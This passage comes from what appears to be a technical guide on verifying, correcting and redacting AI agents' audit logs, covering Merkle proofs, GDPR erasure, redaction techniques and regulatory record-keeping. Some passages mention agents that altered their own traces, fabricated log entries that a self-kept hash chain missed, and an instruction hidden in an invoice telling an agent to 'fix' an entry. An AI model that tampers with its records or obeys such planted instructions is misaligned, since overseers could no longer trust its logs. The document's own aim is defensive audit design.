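Suppose the auditor has the root of a log with eleven entries and wants to check entry 5. The company sends the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of four hashes: one for entry 6, one for entries 7 and 8 together, one for entries 1 to 4, and one for entries 9 to 11. The auditor hashes entry 5, combines the result with the four hashes in that order, and compares the final hash with the root. If they match, entry 5 is in the log and unchanged. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with a common hash function.

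A consistency proof compares two checkpoints and shows that the newer log begins with everything in the older one. Going from ten entries to eleven takes three hashes: one for entries 1 to 8, one for entries 9 and 10, and one for entry 11. Combining the first two should give the auditor the old root, and combining all three should give the new root. This is the proof to ask for after a correction because it shows that the company added to the log without changing the first ten entries.

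Both names come from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Its second version, RFC 9162, uses trees of this kind, and Hood (2026), in *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol*, proposes a log for agents with the same structure. Crosby and Wallach call the two proofs membership proofs and incremental proofs. They also show how to rebuild the tree as it stood at an earlier checkpoint by treating all later entries as empty, which an auditor can use to confirm what the log showed on 15 September.

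An inclusion proof doesn't show whether an entry was later corrected. The company could give entry 5 to a court with a valid proof and leave out entry 11, and the court would not know that anyone had corrected the name. The reader should also ask for every amendment to the entry. Crosby and Wallach describe an extension of the tree that lets the company prove that a list of search results, such as all entries that refer to entry 5, is complete.

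The proofs can reveal tampering only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach's design assumes at least one honest auditor, and they warn that a dishonest log keeper can change an entry without being caught if it knows nobody will check that entry.

### What the hashes don't prove

A valid chain or tree doesn't show that its entries were true when they were written. Entry 5 named the wrong agent from the start, but its hash is still valid. A false amendment would have a valid hash too. Stone (2026) proposes *AIVS*, a format for packaging the record of an agent's session, and acknowledges that a malicious agent could invent its actions and still produce a valid chain.

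The hashes also don't show that the log is complete. If the logging software never recorded an action, there is no entry to hash. Zhao and colleagues argue that if a company submits its own log and leaves out a forbidden action, the entries it signs and the checkpoint computed from them still pass verification. They cite an experiment in which researchers left out or fabricated 28 entries in a log kept by an agent's own software. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

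For the ninety seconds before entry 9, the hashes prove only that the gap was already there on 15 September.

### How Inspect handles corrected scores

Inspect, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute for testing AI models, logs each test with a score for every sample (one question or task). It also has functions for correcting those scores. Inspect's *Log Files* documentation gives the example of a bug in the model that graded the answers. A researcher enters the new score, their name and the reason. Inspect adds the new score to a history that still contains the original, records the edit as an event in the sample's log, and recalculates the totals.

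Inspect's score edits cover much of what an amendment needs. Each edit records the old value, the new value, the author, the time and, optionally, a reason. There are no dedicated fields for an approver, the confidence or the hash of the original score, but researchers can put these in a free-form metadata field. Inspect can also invalidate samples, which amounts to a withdrawal with an author and a reason, but the function that reverses an invalidation takes neither.

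Recalculating the totals is useful because people usually quote the total, not the individual scores. But the recalculation uses the code that defines the total. If someone has changed that code since the test, the new total may reflect both the code change and the corrected score, and the whole difference will look like the effect of the correction. A careful researcher records the code version and keeps the old total, since Inspect's history covers individual scores but doesn't seem to cover totals.

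The main weakness is that the edit history sits in the log file itself, which Inspect overwrites by default when it saves an edited log. Anyone who can save a correction can also delete the history or change a reason. They can also put in someone else's name, because the author is just text that the researcher types. When a team keeps its logs in Amazon's cloud storage, Inspect can block a save if a colleague has changed the log since it was loaded. This prevents accidents, but a dishonest editor can load the latest version first.

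Inspect's history is good evidence of what happened among colleagues who trust each other, but weak evidence if the person who keeps the file is under suspicion. The team could easily strengthen it by saving each edited log as a new file, keeping the original where nobody can change it, and sending the hashes of both to someone outside the team.

### Correcting reports based on a wrong entry

An error in a log spreads to everything that people and programs derive from it, and correcting the log doesn't correct those results. On 15 September, an automatic check relied on the wrong times and reported that a payment had been made without prior approval. That result might also have gone into a weekly compliance report and lowered the agent's score on a dashboard.

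*MemTX* (2026), a system for managing agents' memory, automates part of this work by recording which items came from which others. When someone retracts an item, the system revokes the beliefs that depended on it and sets aside affected summaries until it can rebuild them from the remaining sources. If an agent has already acted on the item, the system logs an obligation to undo the action where possible, and otherwise records that the effects remain. The system does not itself undo anything in the outside world. If the company had suspended P because of entry 5, for example, the company could lift the suspension but couldn't unsend a letter to the supplier.

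The system can only repair uses of the log that someone has recorded. If someone copied a figure into a presentation without recording that they did so, the figure stays wrong. Every report based on a log should therefore list the entries and the checkpoint it used, so that after a correction the custodian can search for reports that used entries 3 to 6.

The corrected report should be a new document with its own date, and it should name the report it replaces and explain what changed. The old report should remain available, marked as replaced, because a manager or regulator may have acted on it.

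Rerunning the original analysis isn't always enough. Under the corrected times, the approval comes before both payments, so a check that looks only for an earlier approval will now clear both. But the approval covered only one payment, so an automatic rerun would fix the first report's error about the first payment and introduce a new error about the second. Someone has to read the annotation in entry 13 and change the check so that it matches each payment with its own approval.

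### Whether new audit formats allow amendments

Several proposed formats for agents' audit logs appeared in 2026, four of them as Internet-Drafts. These are working documents of the IETF, which develops internet standards. A draft has no official standing and expires after six months at most. All four formats protect the log against changes, but none defines an entry type for amendments.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines seven types of entry, such as tool calls, decisions and errors. Each session should end with a closing entry, and software that checks the log must confirm that this entry comes last. An amendment added after the closing entry would fail the check, so it would have to go into a new session that refers to the old one. The format also requires prompts and outputs to be stored only as hashes, so an amendment to a prompt couldn't show the old and new text.

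Sharif requires that times within a session never go backwards. If P and Q had kept separate logs, this rule wouldn't have exposed machine B's clock, because a clock that is always 412 seconds fast still moves forward. Sharif also requires the software to raise an alert if a clock drifts by more than a tenth of a second, which would have exposed the error.

Stone's format allows any text as an entry's type, so a company could write "amendment". But the hash covers only seven fields, including the time and the name of the tool, and leaves out the inputs and outputs. Someone could change a payment in those fields from 48,200 euros to 4,820, and the chain would still pass verification. The signature would pass too, because it covers only the chain. An amendment's old and new values would presumably go in the same unprotected fields. Stone states that changing any field is detectable, but the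 formula he gives doesn't detect changes to fields outside the hash.

PALA-1, by Sparysh and Verteletskyi, is a format for robots and other devices that may have no network connection. It has twelve types of record, including one for dropped records and one for destroyed encryption keys. A general "event" record could hold an amendment if everyone using the format agreed on what it should contain. Each record also stores the time of day and a count of nanoseconds since the device started. The count keeps running steadily when someone resets the time of day, so it would make a wrong clock easier to correct.

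In *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), the component that enforces the rules on the agent also writes the log. It checks the log after each new entry and adds an anomaly entry if it finds a problem, such as a human decision without the request that led to it. No person or other program may write, change or suppress these records. This protects the log from its owner, but it also means that Lind couldn't add her findings.

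| Format | Place for an amendment | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Sharif | A new session, with a new entry type | The closing entry has to come last |
| Stone | An ordinary entry with a new label | The hash leaves out the contents |
| Sparysh and Verteletskyi | A general event record | Users have to agree on the contents |
| Sato | None apparent | Investigators can't write entries |

These formats probably lack a standard way to amend an entry because they were designed to stop a company from rewriting its log, not to handle honest errors. A company can add its own amendment type to most of them. But if each company invents its own, an auditor's software won't recognise the amendments and will show P's name without any warning, so the formats need a shared amendment type more than stronger hashes.

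### Renewing old signatures

Many logs also have digital signatures. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the signed data. If someone finds a flaw in the mathematics behind a type of signature, they could forge a log that appears to date from 2026, and a genuine signature of that type would no longer prove much. Companies keep some logs for seven years or longer, and such a flaw could be found in that time.

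The custodian can fix this by renewing the signature while it is still secure. The custodian checks that the old signature is valid, then asks an independent timestamping service to sign the log and the old signature together using a newer algorithm. The old signature has to stay, because the new one only shows that the old one existed before anyone could forge it. If the hash function is the weak part, the custodian also has to compute new hashes from the original entries, which is another reason to keep the sealed copy.

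The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, says that each company found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The statement doesn't name any algorithms, so custodians can't tell whether the weaknesses affect ECDSA P-256, the only signature type Sharif's format allows, or Ed25519, which Stone and Sato use.

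Existing signatures still have value if the weakness in their algorithm poses no immediate threat, but custodians should find out now which algorithms each log depends on. Logs that have to last for years should get an additional signature under one of the newer standards. This takes little work, because the custodian can sign one checkpoint instead of every entry. The custodian has to add the new signature before anyone can forge the old ones, because a signature added later can't show which of the old ones are genuine.

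The checkpoints in the auditor's inbox are useful as long as the hash function remains secure and the auditor keeps the emails. They don't depend on the company's signatures.

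## Removing personal data and secrets

The corrections to entries 3 to 6 leave the original values in the log, but entry 2 can't be corrected that way. The access token and the customer's home address in that entry are accurate, but people shouldn't be able to read them. The custodian may have to remove them, and every later reader will then have less to check.

### What data-protection law requires

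The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people two rights that affect logs. Under Article 16, a person can have inaccurate data about them corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement. Under Article 17, a person can have data about them erased on several grounds, for example if the company no longer needs it for its original purpose. A company also has to delete data it no longer needs even if nobody asks.

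The right to correction is fairly easy to reconcile with a permanent log. If the order database held the customer's old address, the log correctly shows what P received, so an annotation with her new address is enough. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's data-protection authorities, accepts in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) that a later entry cancelling an earlier one can sometimes satisfy this right, even though the earlier entry stays visible. In other cases, the wrong data must be removed.

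The right to erasure conflicts with a permanent log, but Article 17(3) of the GDPR contains exceptions. A company can keep personal data only as far as it needs to in order to comply with a legal obligation under EU or member state law, or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. The first exception covers retention laws. The EDPB's example is anti-money-laundering rules that require companies to keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after a business relationship ends. An American court's preservation order would not fall under this exception by itself, because it isn't an obligation under EU or member state law.

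The exception for legal claims covers a lawsuit over P's double payment, but only "to the extent" that keeping the data is necessary. The supplier's case would depend on amounts, times and approvals, so the company would struggle to explain why it needs to keep a customer's home address for years. The company can more easily justify keeping a sealed copy of the whole entry early on, when nobody knows what the dispute will be about.

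The EDPB wrote its guidelines for blockchains, which are logs linked by hashes and usually copied to many participants. It published a draft in April 2025 and adopted the final version in July 2026 with very few changes, according to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*. The guidelines only partly cover chains that a single organisation controls for its own use, but the EDPB suggests the same protective measures could help there.

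The EDPB advises keeping personal data off the chain, even in encrypted or hashed form, and storing only a proof that the data existed. If someone asks for erasure, the company deletes the data held elsewhere, and what remains on the chain must no longer identify the person. The emptied entry has "lost all its semantics" but still lets people verify the entries around it. The EDPB also rejects technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the law. A company that keeps a log on its own servers would have an even weaker excuse, since it can delete any entry.

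The test for whether data "no longer identifies" a person may still change. The EDPB opened a consultation on draft anonymisation guidelines in 2026, according to Gornitzky's *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026).

### Removing as little as possible

The best way to protect sensitive data is not to record it. The logging code could have kept the order number, supplier and amount from the database's reply and dropped the rest. A filter can also recognise access tokens by their format and remove them before the entry reaches the collector. *Mandato* (2026), a design for holding agents to signed permissions, logs a hash in place of a sensitive argument, so the company can later prove what the value was without keeping it in the log.

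But an investigator can't recover data that was never logged. P's model read the whole reply, including the address field. If someone typed an instruction to the agent there, a filter that drops addresses would also drop the evidence of it.

If the data is already in the log, the next option is to restrict access to it. Engineers can work with a view of entry 2 that hides both fields, and the system records every time someone opens the full version. This is enough as long as the company has a good reason to keep the data.

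When the log has to go to an outsider, the company can redact a copy and leave the original unchanged. Whoever prepares the copy has to delete the sensitive text, not just cover it. A black box drawn over a line in a PDF often leaves the words underneath selectable, and anyone can unhide a hidden spreadsheet column.

Removing data from the original log is the last resort. It is justified when the law requires erasure and no exception applies, or when the danger of keeping the data clearly outweighs its value as evidence. An access token rarely justifies removal, because the company can revoke it.

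### How to remove a field without breaking the chain

Deleting an address from a hash-chained log normally looks like tampering. Four techniques avoid this, but all require setup before the collector writes the entry.

The simplest is to hash each field separately with a salt, a long random number that the collector draws afresh for every field. For a field with value v and salt s, the collector computes

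c = H(s, field name, v)

and then builds the entry's hash from the field hashes instead of the text:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

To remove the address, the custodian deletes the value and its salt but keeps the field hash. An auditor can compute the other field hashes from their contents, use the stored hash for the address, and get the same h(i). The chain still passes verification, and the auditor can see that a field called "address" once held a value.

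Without a salt, the hash left in the log would reveal the deleted value. There are ten billion possible ten-digit telephone numbers, and a computer that tests a billion guesses a second can hash them all in ten seconds and find the match. Home addresses are even easier to recover, because most countries have far fewer than ten billion of them. With a 128-bit salt, testing a single telephone number against every possible salt would take the same computer about 10²² years. The custodian has to delete the salt along with the value, because anyone who finds the salt can recover the number in ten seconds. Each field needs its own salt, because the custodian couldn't delete a shared one without losing the ability to verify every other field.

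A second technique is to encrypt each field with its own key, compute the chain from the encrypted text, and destroy the key when the content must be removed. This is especially useful when there are many backups, because the field becomes unreadable in all of them at once. It fails if anyone has kept a copy of the key or can derive it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive each event's key from a parent key that covers a longer period, so destroying only the event's key isn't enough. The custodian also has to destroy the parent key, or replace it in a way that keeps the other events readable.

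The EDPB regards encrypted personal data as personal data and warns that it is unintelligible only until someone breaks the algorithm. *aiAuthZ* reduces this risk by clearing the encrypted text as well. It keeps the row, marks it as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain. The chain still passes verification because the row hashes cover digests of the content, not the encrypted text. But if those digests are unsalted, a short value such as a telephone number is as easy to guess as before.

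A redactable signature, unlike an ordinary one, stays valid for the rest of the text when someone other than the signer removes a permitted part. In a simple version, the signer hashes each field with a salt and signs the hashes together. If the order database had signed its reply this way, the company could remove the address and still prove to the supplier's lawyer that the rest came from the database. The signer has to choose the removable parts carefully, because someone who can remove any part could turn "do not pay" into "pay". Some versions hide that anything is missing, which makes them unsuitable for a log.

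The most powerful technique is the chameleon hash, which Ateniese and others proposed for blockchains in 2017. With an ordinary hash, nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same hash. With a chameleon hash, the holder of a secret key can. In a basic version, the hash of a message m depends only on the sum m + x·r, where x is the secret key and r is a number stored with the message. Suppose x is 3, m is 5 and r is 4, so that the sum is 17. To change the message to 8, the key holder changes r to 3, and the sum is again 17. (Real systems use enormous numbers and hide the sum, so that others can check the hash without learning x.)

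In this basic version, anyone who sees the old and new pairs can work out the key. The message rose by 3 while r fell by 1, so x must be 3. Ateniese and others therefore use a stronger construction that stays secure after a rewrite. They also suggest dividing the key among several parties so that none can rewrite the chain alone.

A chameleon hash lets the key holder edit an entry without breaking the chain, which removes the protection the chain was supposed to provide. The key holder can delete an address, but can also change 48,200 euros to 4,820, and the auditor's old checkpoint will match in both cases. This makes it a poor choice for a log that may be used against its owner. If a company uses one anyway, outsiders should hold part of the key, and the auditor should also keep an ordinary hash of each entry.

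| Technique | What survives the removal | Whom the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Salted hash for each field | Proof that the other fields are unchanged, and that a field is missing | The custodian, to have deleted the value and salt everywhere |
| Encryption with a destroyed key | The encrypted text and the whole chain | Whoever held the key, and the strength of the encryption |
| Redactable signature | The signer's proof for the remaining parts | The signer, to have made only harmless parts removable |
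| Chameleon hash | A chain that passes verification, with no sign of the change | Every key holder, for the entire contents of the log |

Salted field hashes are the best default for an agent's log because they let the custodian remove content but not rewrite it. A company with many backups can also encrypt the values.

### Redacting entry 2

The company in the invented example prepared none of this, so I. Brandt, the records manager, has to redact entry 2 by hand.

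The company revokes the token first, on 15 September, the day after the payment. Someone could have used it before then, so Brandt asks for the order database's list of every request made with it. If the database gives each token a public identifier, she records that identifier so that an investigator can trace the token's use without seeing the token.

A legal hold applies, so the sealed copy keeps both fields. Before Brandt removes them from the live log, M. Sorel of internal audit reads them to check that they contain only an address and a token, and no instruction to the agent. Brandt then replaces each field with a marked redaction and adds an entry explaining the change.

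| Field | Entry 15 |
|---|---|
| Kind | Redaction |
| Entry concerned | 2 |
| Removed | A customer's home address; an access token |
| Reasons | Personal data with no bearing on the payment; a login secret |
| Still visible | The time, the agent, the order number and the rest of the database's reply |
| Checked before removal | M. Sorel read both fields and found no instructions to the agent |
| Location of the original | Sealed copy of 15 September, until the legal hold ends |
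| No longer possible to check from the live log | Whether the address matched the order; which token P received; the hashes of entries 1 and 2 |
| Author and approver | I. Brandt; M. Sorel |
| Time of writing | 23 September 2026, 15:30:00 |

Entry 1 is on the list because Brandt hashed whole entries, so an auditor needs the full text of entry 2 to connect entry 1 to a checkpoint. Entries 3 onwards are still easy to verify, starting from the stored value of h(2). The outside auditor therefore opens the sealed copy, recomputes the chain, and confirms in writing that the redacted entry differs from the original in only two fields. Everyone else has to rely on the auditor's word, but they could have checked for themselves if Brandt had hashed each field separately with a salt.

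The old hash of entry 2 doesn't endanger the customer as long as the token stays secret. Anyone testing addresses against the hash would also have to guess the token, which is long and random and so works as an accidental salt. The company should therefore keep the token secret even after revoking it.

The address is also in machine A's local file, the backups, the investigator's working copy and the model provider's records, since P's model received it as part of the reply. Brandt has to deal with each of these copies, or people with access to them can still read the customer's address. When the hold ends, she also deletes the sealed original, and Sorel's note becomes the only evidence of what the two fields contained.

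### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The publishers' copyright case against OpenAI shows how a court can use logs that contain personal data. The publishers wanted 20 million ChatGPT conversations to see how people use it to produce text that allegedly infringes the publishers' copyrights. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the complete logs with users' identities removed, Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). In December she refused to reconsider because OpenAI had raised no new facts, Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

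OpenAI had offered to search the logs itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's rejection of this offer. In his ruling on 5 January 2026, Stein found that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

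Wang thought that conversations unrelated to the publishers' articles could also be relevant, because OpenAI was arguing that its copying was fair use. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three privacy safeguards she relied on: a reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identities, and a protective order that restricts what the parties can do with the material.

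The protective order is important because removing identities doesn't make a conversation anonymous. A user who describes their job, their town and an illness may be easy to recognise even without a name. But removing too much can destroy evidence. A program that deletes every personal name might also delete the byline from a copied article.

Replacing each name in an agent's log with a consistent label, such as "customer 1", often helps because an investigator can then see that two entries concern the same person without learning who it is. The company can still look up the name, so the labelled data remains personal data under the GDPR.

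### Telling readers what is missing

A redacted document needs a statement of who removed material, why, and whether the removal matters. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, publishes such statements with its reviews of AI companies. These statements are a good template for redacted logs because METR often sees material that its readers cannot.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic, the company under review, could veto publication or redact any part. They add that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review. Disclosing these powers is useful even though nothing was redacted, because readers learn what the company could have done. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)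 describes a different arrangement for a later assessment, in which Anthropic could redact any non-public information and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public. It asked what kind of material they contained, whether Anthropic's stated reasons for withholding them were right, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had said that four of the redactions protected intellectual property, but METR found that one of those four passages contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. METR judged that publishing the passages would harm Anthropic somewhat without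 telling the public much more about the risk, but it thought that part of one passage could have been published with little harm.

This kind of review covers only material removed from a document, not anything the company left out from the start. Anthropic gave METR further information in private correspondence, and METR did not assess whether the report should have included it. Similarly, a redaction entry in a log does not cover fields that the logging code never captured.

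A short statement about redactions can also leave out a lot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) has one sentence on redactions for all four companies, saying that no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions except where noted. METR acknowledges that it noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant, and that companies removed some supporting details without any note. It also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, partly to preserve its working relationships with the companies. Marking every redaction in a log where it occurs, however minor, avoids this problem and takes almost no effort.

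### Redaction that protects the company

The customer's address has nothing to do with whether P paid twice, so removing it protects her and barely hinders an investigator. When a company removes its own secrets, it may be removing the most important evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information from the public: malicious actors could use it, or it is commercially sensitive, like details of computing power and training. These can be good reasons, but the company applying them also has an interest in the outcome, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it removed a real secret or something embarrassing.

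Redactions led to a dispute in the UK Parliament after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had redacted parts of the report, and a House of Commons committee asked for the full version. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December because the missing information could help other developers move faster. She accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing the material, but argued that the committee should still receive it because it would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

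Byrne's distinction is sound, although each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. Commercial secrecy is a reason to limit who sees a passage, but it seldom justifies preventing everyone outside the company from checking it. The court in the ChatGPT case treated private conversations in much the same way.

Anyone who shortens or redacts a log entry should keep the words that express doubt, because even a small omission can matter. For example, Anthropic's public risk report from August 2026 said the speed-up in its research was "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but because of the omission, readers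 couldn't tell how close that estimate was to two.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible, so that other experts can form their own view and judge whether the investigators did their work well. She accepts that intellectual property makes complete openness impossible.

Suppose the purchasing company wants to remove P's standing instructions from the copy for the supplier's lawyer because it considers them a trade secret. The instructions may contain the rule that made P pay again when the bank was slow to reply, so without them the lawyer can't tell whether the fault lay with the company or with its payment service. The company should show them to the lawyer under a confidentiality agreement, or let an independent expert read them and report on any retry rule. If it removes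 them anyway, it should label the redaction with its own name and the reason "commercial interest", so that nobody thinks the redaction was made to protect a customer.

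## Who may correct a log, by when, and who must be told

R. Lind proposed the correction to entry 5, M. Sorel of internal audit approved it, and the collector that I. Brandt looks after added it to the log. None of the three works in the purchasing team, whose agent paid the supplier twice. The same correction made by the head of purchasing alone would be just as accurate, but an outsider would have much less reason to believe it.

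### Proposer, approver and custodian

The proposer gathers the evidence and drafts the amendment. The approver checks the evidence and can refuse. The custodian adds the approved text and keeps everything else intact. A proposer who could also approve could get an amendment through without convincing anyone else, and a custodian who could also write amendments could change the log and hide the change.

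Software can enforce this division. The collector can reject any amendment that lacks digital signatures from two different people, one on a list of proposers and one on a list of approvers. The custodian must be on neither list. The engineers who run the collector could still bypass the check, so someone outside the company needs to hold checkpoints.

The invented company broke its own rule in entry 15, where Brandt was both custodian and author of the redaction. Sorel's approval and the outside auditor's comparison with the sealed copy made up for most of this, but someone else should have proposed the redaction. A small company without three suitable people can use its outside accountant as approver. It may combine other roles, but the approver should never also be responsible for the agent.

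The purchasing team wanted to delete entry 8, apparently in good faith. If the team had been able to amend the log, it would have erased the record of the second payment. Excluding the team from decisions about the log therefore does not imply that it is dishonest. The team should still be able to give the proposer evidence, because it often knows things that nobody else does, such as that the earlier export repeated lines.

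The agent should not be able to amend its own logs. Some agents that could write to their own traces have altered them. Even an agent with no such tendency could follow an outsider's instruction to "fix" an entry, such as one hidden in a supplier's invoice.

### What AI systems may contribute

An agent can still usefully report suspected errors in its log. Suppose sub-agent Q had sent a note on 14 September: "Entry 5 names P, but the tool-call number belongs to a request from Q." The collector would store this disputed-entry note separately and label it as the agent's statement. The log viewer would mark entry 5 as disputed without changing its value, so an investigator would know where to look.

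The note is more useful if the agent writes it during the run, while the model's input still contains the original exchange. A new session a week later may have only the log, so its note would be another interpretation of it. Either way, the note should point to evidence that someone can check. The company should also limit the number of notes per run, since an agent that disputes every unfavourable entry would make the important disputes hard to find.

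It's harder to decide whether AI systems should propose corrections. Suppose machine B wrote 3,000 other entries on the day its clock was fast. A program can subtract 412 seconds from all of them in a moment, while a person would take days or, more likely, leave them wrong. But a language model can also write a convincing justification for a false correction, and one bad rule can corrupt thousands of entries. Human review may not catch these errors, because people who approve hundreds of machine proposals a day tend to stop reading them.

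Whether a person must examine a correction depends on what it changes, however simple the arithmetic. Entry 6 needs the same subtraction as the rest, but its new time determines whether the company broke its rule on prior approval, so a person has to examine it. An AI system can reasonably propose the other corrections if a human approved the correction rule beforehand, software can check the grounds, and each amendment names the system and its version. The system should use a different model from the agent's, because two copies of one model may make the same mistake.

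The approver can then check a random sample. If a share p of the corrections is wrong, a sample of n corrections contains at least one wrong one with a probability of about

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of the 3,000 are wrong, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. If only three are wrong, the same sample will miss all of them about 86% of the time. Because sampling usually catches a bad rule but often misses a rare mistake, a person should always check names, amounts and approvals.

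### How other industries correct their records

Drug makers, stockbrokers and derivatives traders have had to correct electronic records under regulators' supervision for years, and their rules differ because their regulators have different concerns.

**US drug regulation.** Companies that keep electronic records for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must follow Part 11 of its regulations. In August 2026, the official online text, eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), still listed the 1997 rule as its source. Section 11.10(e) requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail that independently records when operators create, modify or delete records. Changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information", and the company must keep the trail at least as long as the records. Section 11.10(d) limits access to authorised people.

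Section 11.10(e) doesn't require a reason for a change, but the FDA's separate rule for laboratory studies does, as FDAnews' *Audit Trails Remain Critical Defense During FDA Inspection* points out. Under that rule, a change must leave the original legible, give the reason and the date, and identify the person responsible. Section 11.10(e) is almost thirty years old, but compliance still isn't routine. Buta, writing for the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, calls it one of the most under-implemented requirements for such systems, because many teams think a list of who changed what and when is enough. The rule to adopt for an agent's log is that a correction must never hide the original, and that software outside the editor's control must record the change.

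**US stockbrokers.** Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used to require brokers with electronic records to store them in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. In 2022 the SEC added an alternative. A broker may now use a system that allows changes if it keeps records "in a manner that permits the recreation of an original record" (quoted in WilmerHale, *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers*, 2022) and logs the date and time of each creation, change and deletion. The SEC's guide, *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers*, confirms that brokers may still use unalterable storage.

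According to the law firm Davis Polk, brokers wanted the change because they were keeping one set of records for daily business and a second, unalterable set only for regulators. They typically answered regulators' requests from the first set anyway, and hardly anyone read the second. A company that keeps a sealed log and a separate, freely edited working log could easily end up in the same position.

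The audit-trail option is only as trustworthy as the people who administer the trail. The keeper of an agent's log can avoid choosing between an audit trail and unalterable storage by making every correction a new entry. The whole log can then be kept in unalterable storage, and anyone can recreate the original by ignoring the later entries. The SEC's rule adds a test that a custodian can run by picking an amended entry and trying to produce the original.

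The US exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, run the **Consolidated Audit Trail**, a central database of orders and trades in shares and options. Its operator checks the data that brokers submit and tells them about errors, but the brokers make the corrections, according to CAT NMS Plan's *Error Correction Overview* (2019). Under the plan's terms, which Law Insider's *Error Reporting* reproduces, brokers learn of errors by noon on the day after the trade and must send corrected data by 8 a.m. on the third trading day after it. The same deadline applies however many times a correction is rejected, and the operator marks any correction that misses it as late, according to CAT NMS Plan's published answers to brokers. Brokers must also correct errors that are found long afterwards.

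Here the party whose conduct is on record corrects its own data. The risk is lower because an outsider holds the database and sees both the original and the corrected version. This suggests that a company could safely do more of its own correcting if someone else kept its agents' logs.

The plan initially capped error rates at 5%. In March 2026, the rates were 0.4606% for shares and 0.1420% for options, according to CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update* (2026). The operator also publishes daily rates before and after adjusting for corrections. In the January issue, adjustment lowered one overall rate for 29 December 2025 from 0.0337% to 0.0245%.

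These rates mostly measure the errors that a computer can detect. FINRA's *Consolidated Audit Trail* lists two common failings: brokers miss the three-day deadline, and they leave inaccurate data uncorrected, including data that never triggered an error message. Entry 5 would not trigger one, because P is a valid name in the right format. Before the deadline took effect, brokers called it a significant burden and questioned whether they could meet it.

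The database may change further. On 27 March 2026 the SEC approved a plan to cut the database's costs (*Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan*, 2026). Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026) reports that a wider review is continuing.

**EU derivatives reporting.** A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Companies in the EU report their derivatives to central databases under a law called EMIR, and each report carries a code for its purpose. *Guidelines for reporting under EMIR* (2023), from the EU's securities markets authority, ESMA, have applied since 29 April 2024 and distinguish a modification from a correction. They also have separate parts on the codes for a report made in error and for reviving a contract, according to the contents list at Better Regulation.

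| Code | When a company uses it | Equivalent in the invented log |
|---|---|---|
| Modify | The parties changed the contract | The supplier returns the second payment, so the log gains a new entry for the refund |
| Correct | An earlier report contained wrong data | Entry 11 replaces P with Q |
| Error | The company should never have made the report, for example because no contract existed | Lind withdraws a reconstructed request that belonged to another customer |
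| Revive | Someone cancelled or ended the contract in the database by mistake | The model provider finds that the request was P's after all, and Lind restores the reconstruction |

Readers of old data need to know whether a change was a modification or a correction. The old value was right until the day of the change if it was modified, but was never right if it was corrected. If a log labels both as "update", readers have to guess which one happened, and a count of corrections is useless because ordinary business changes will far outnumber the errors.

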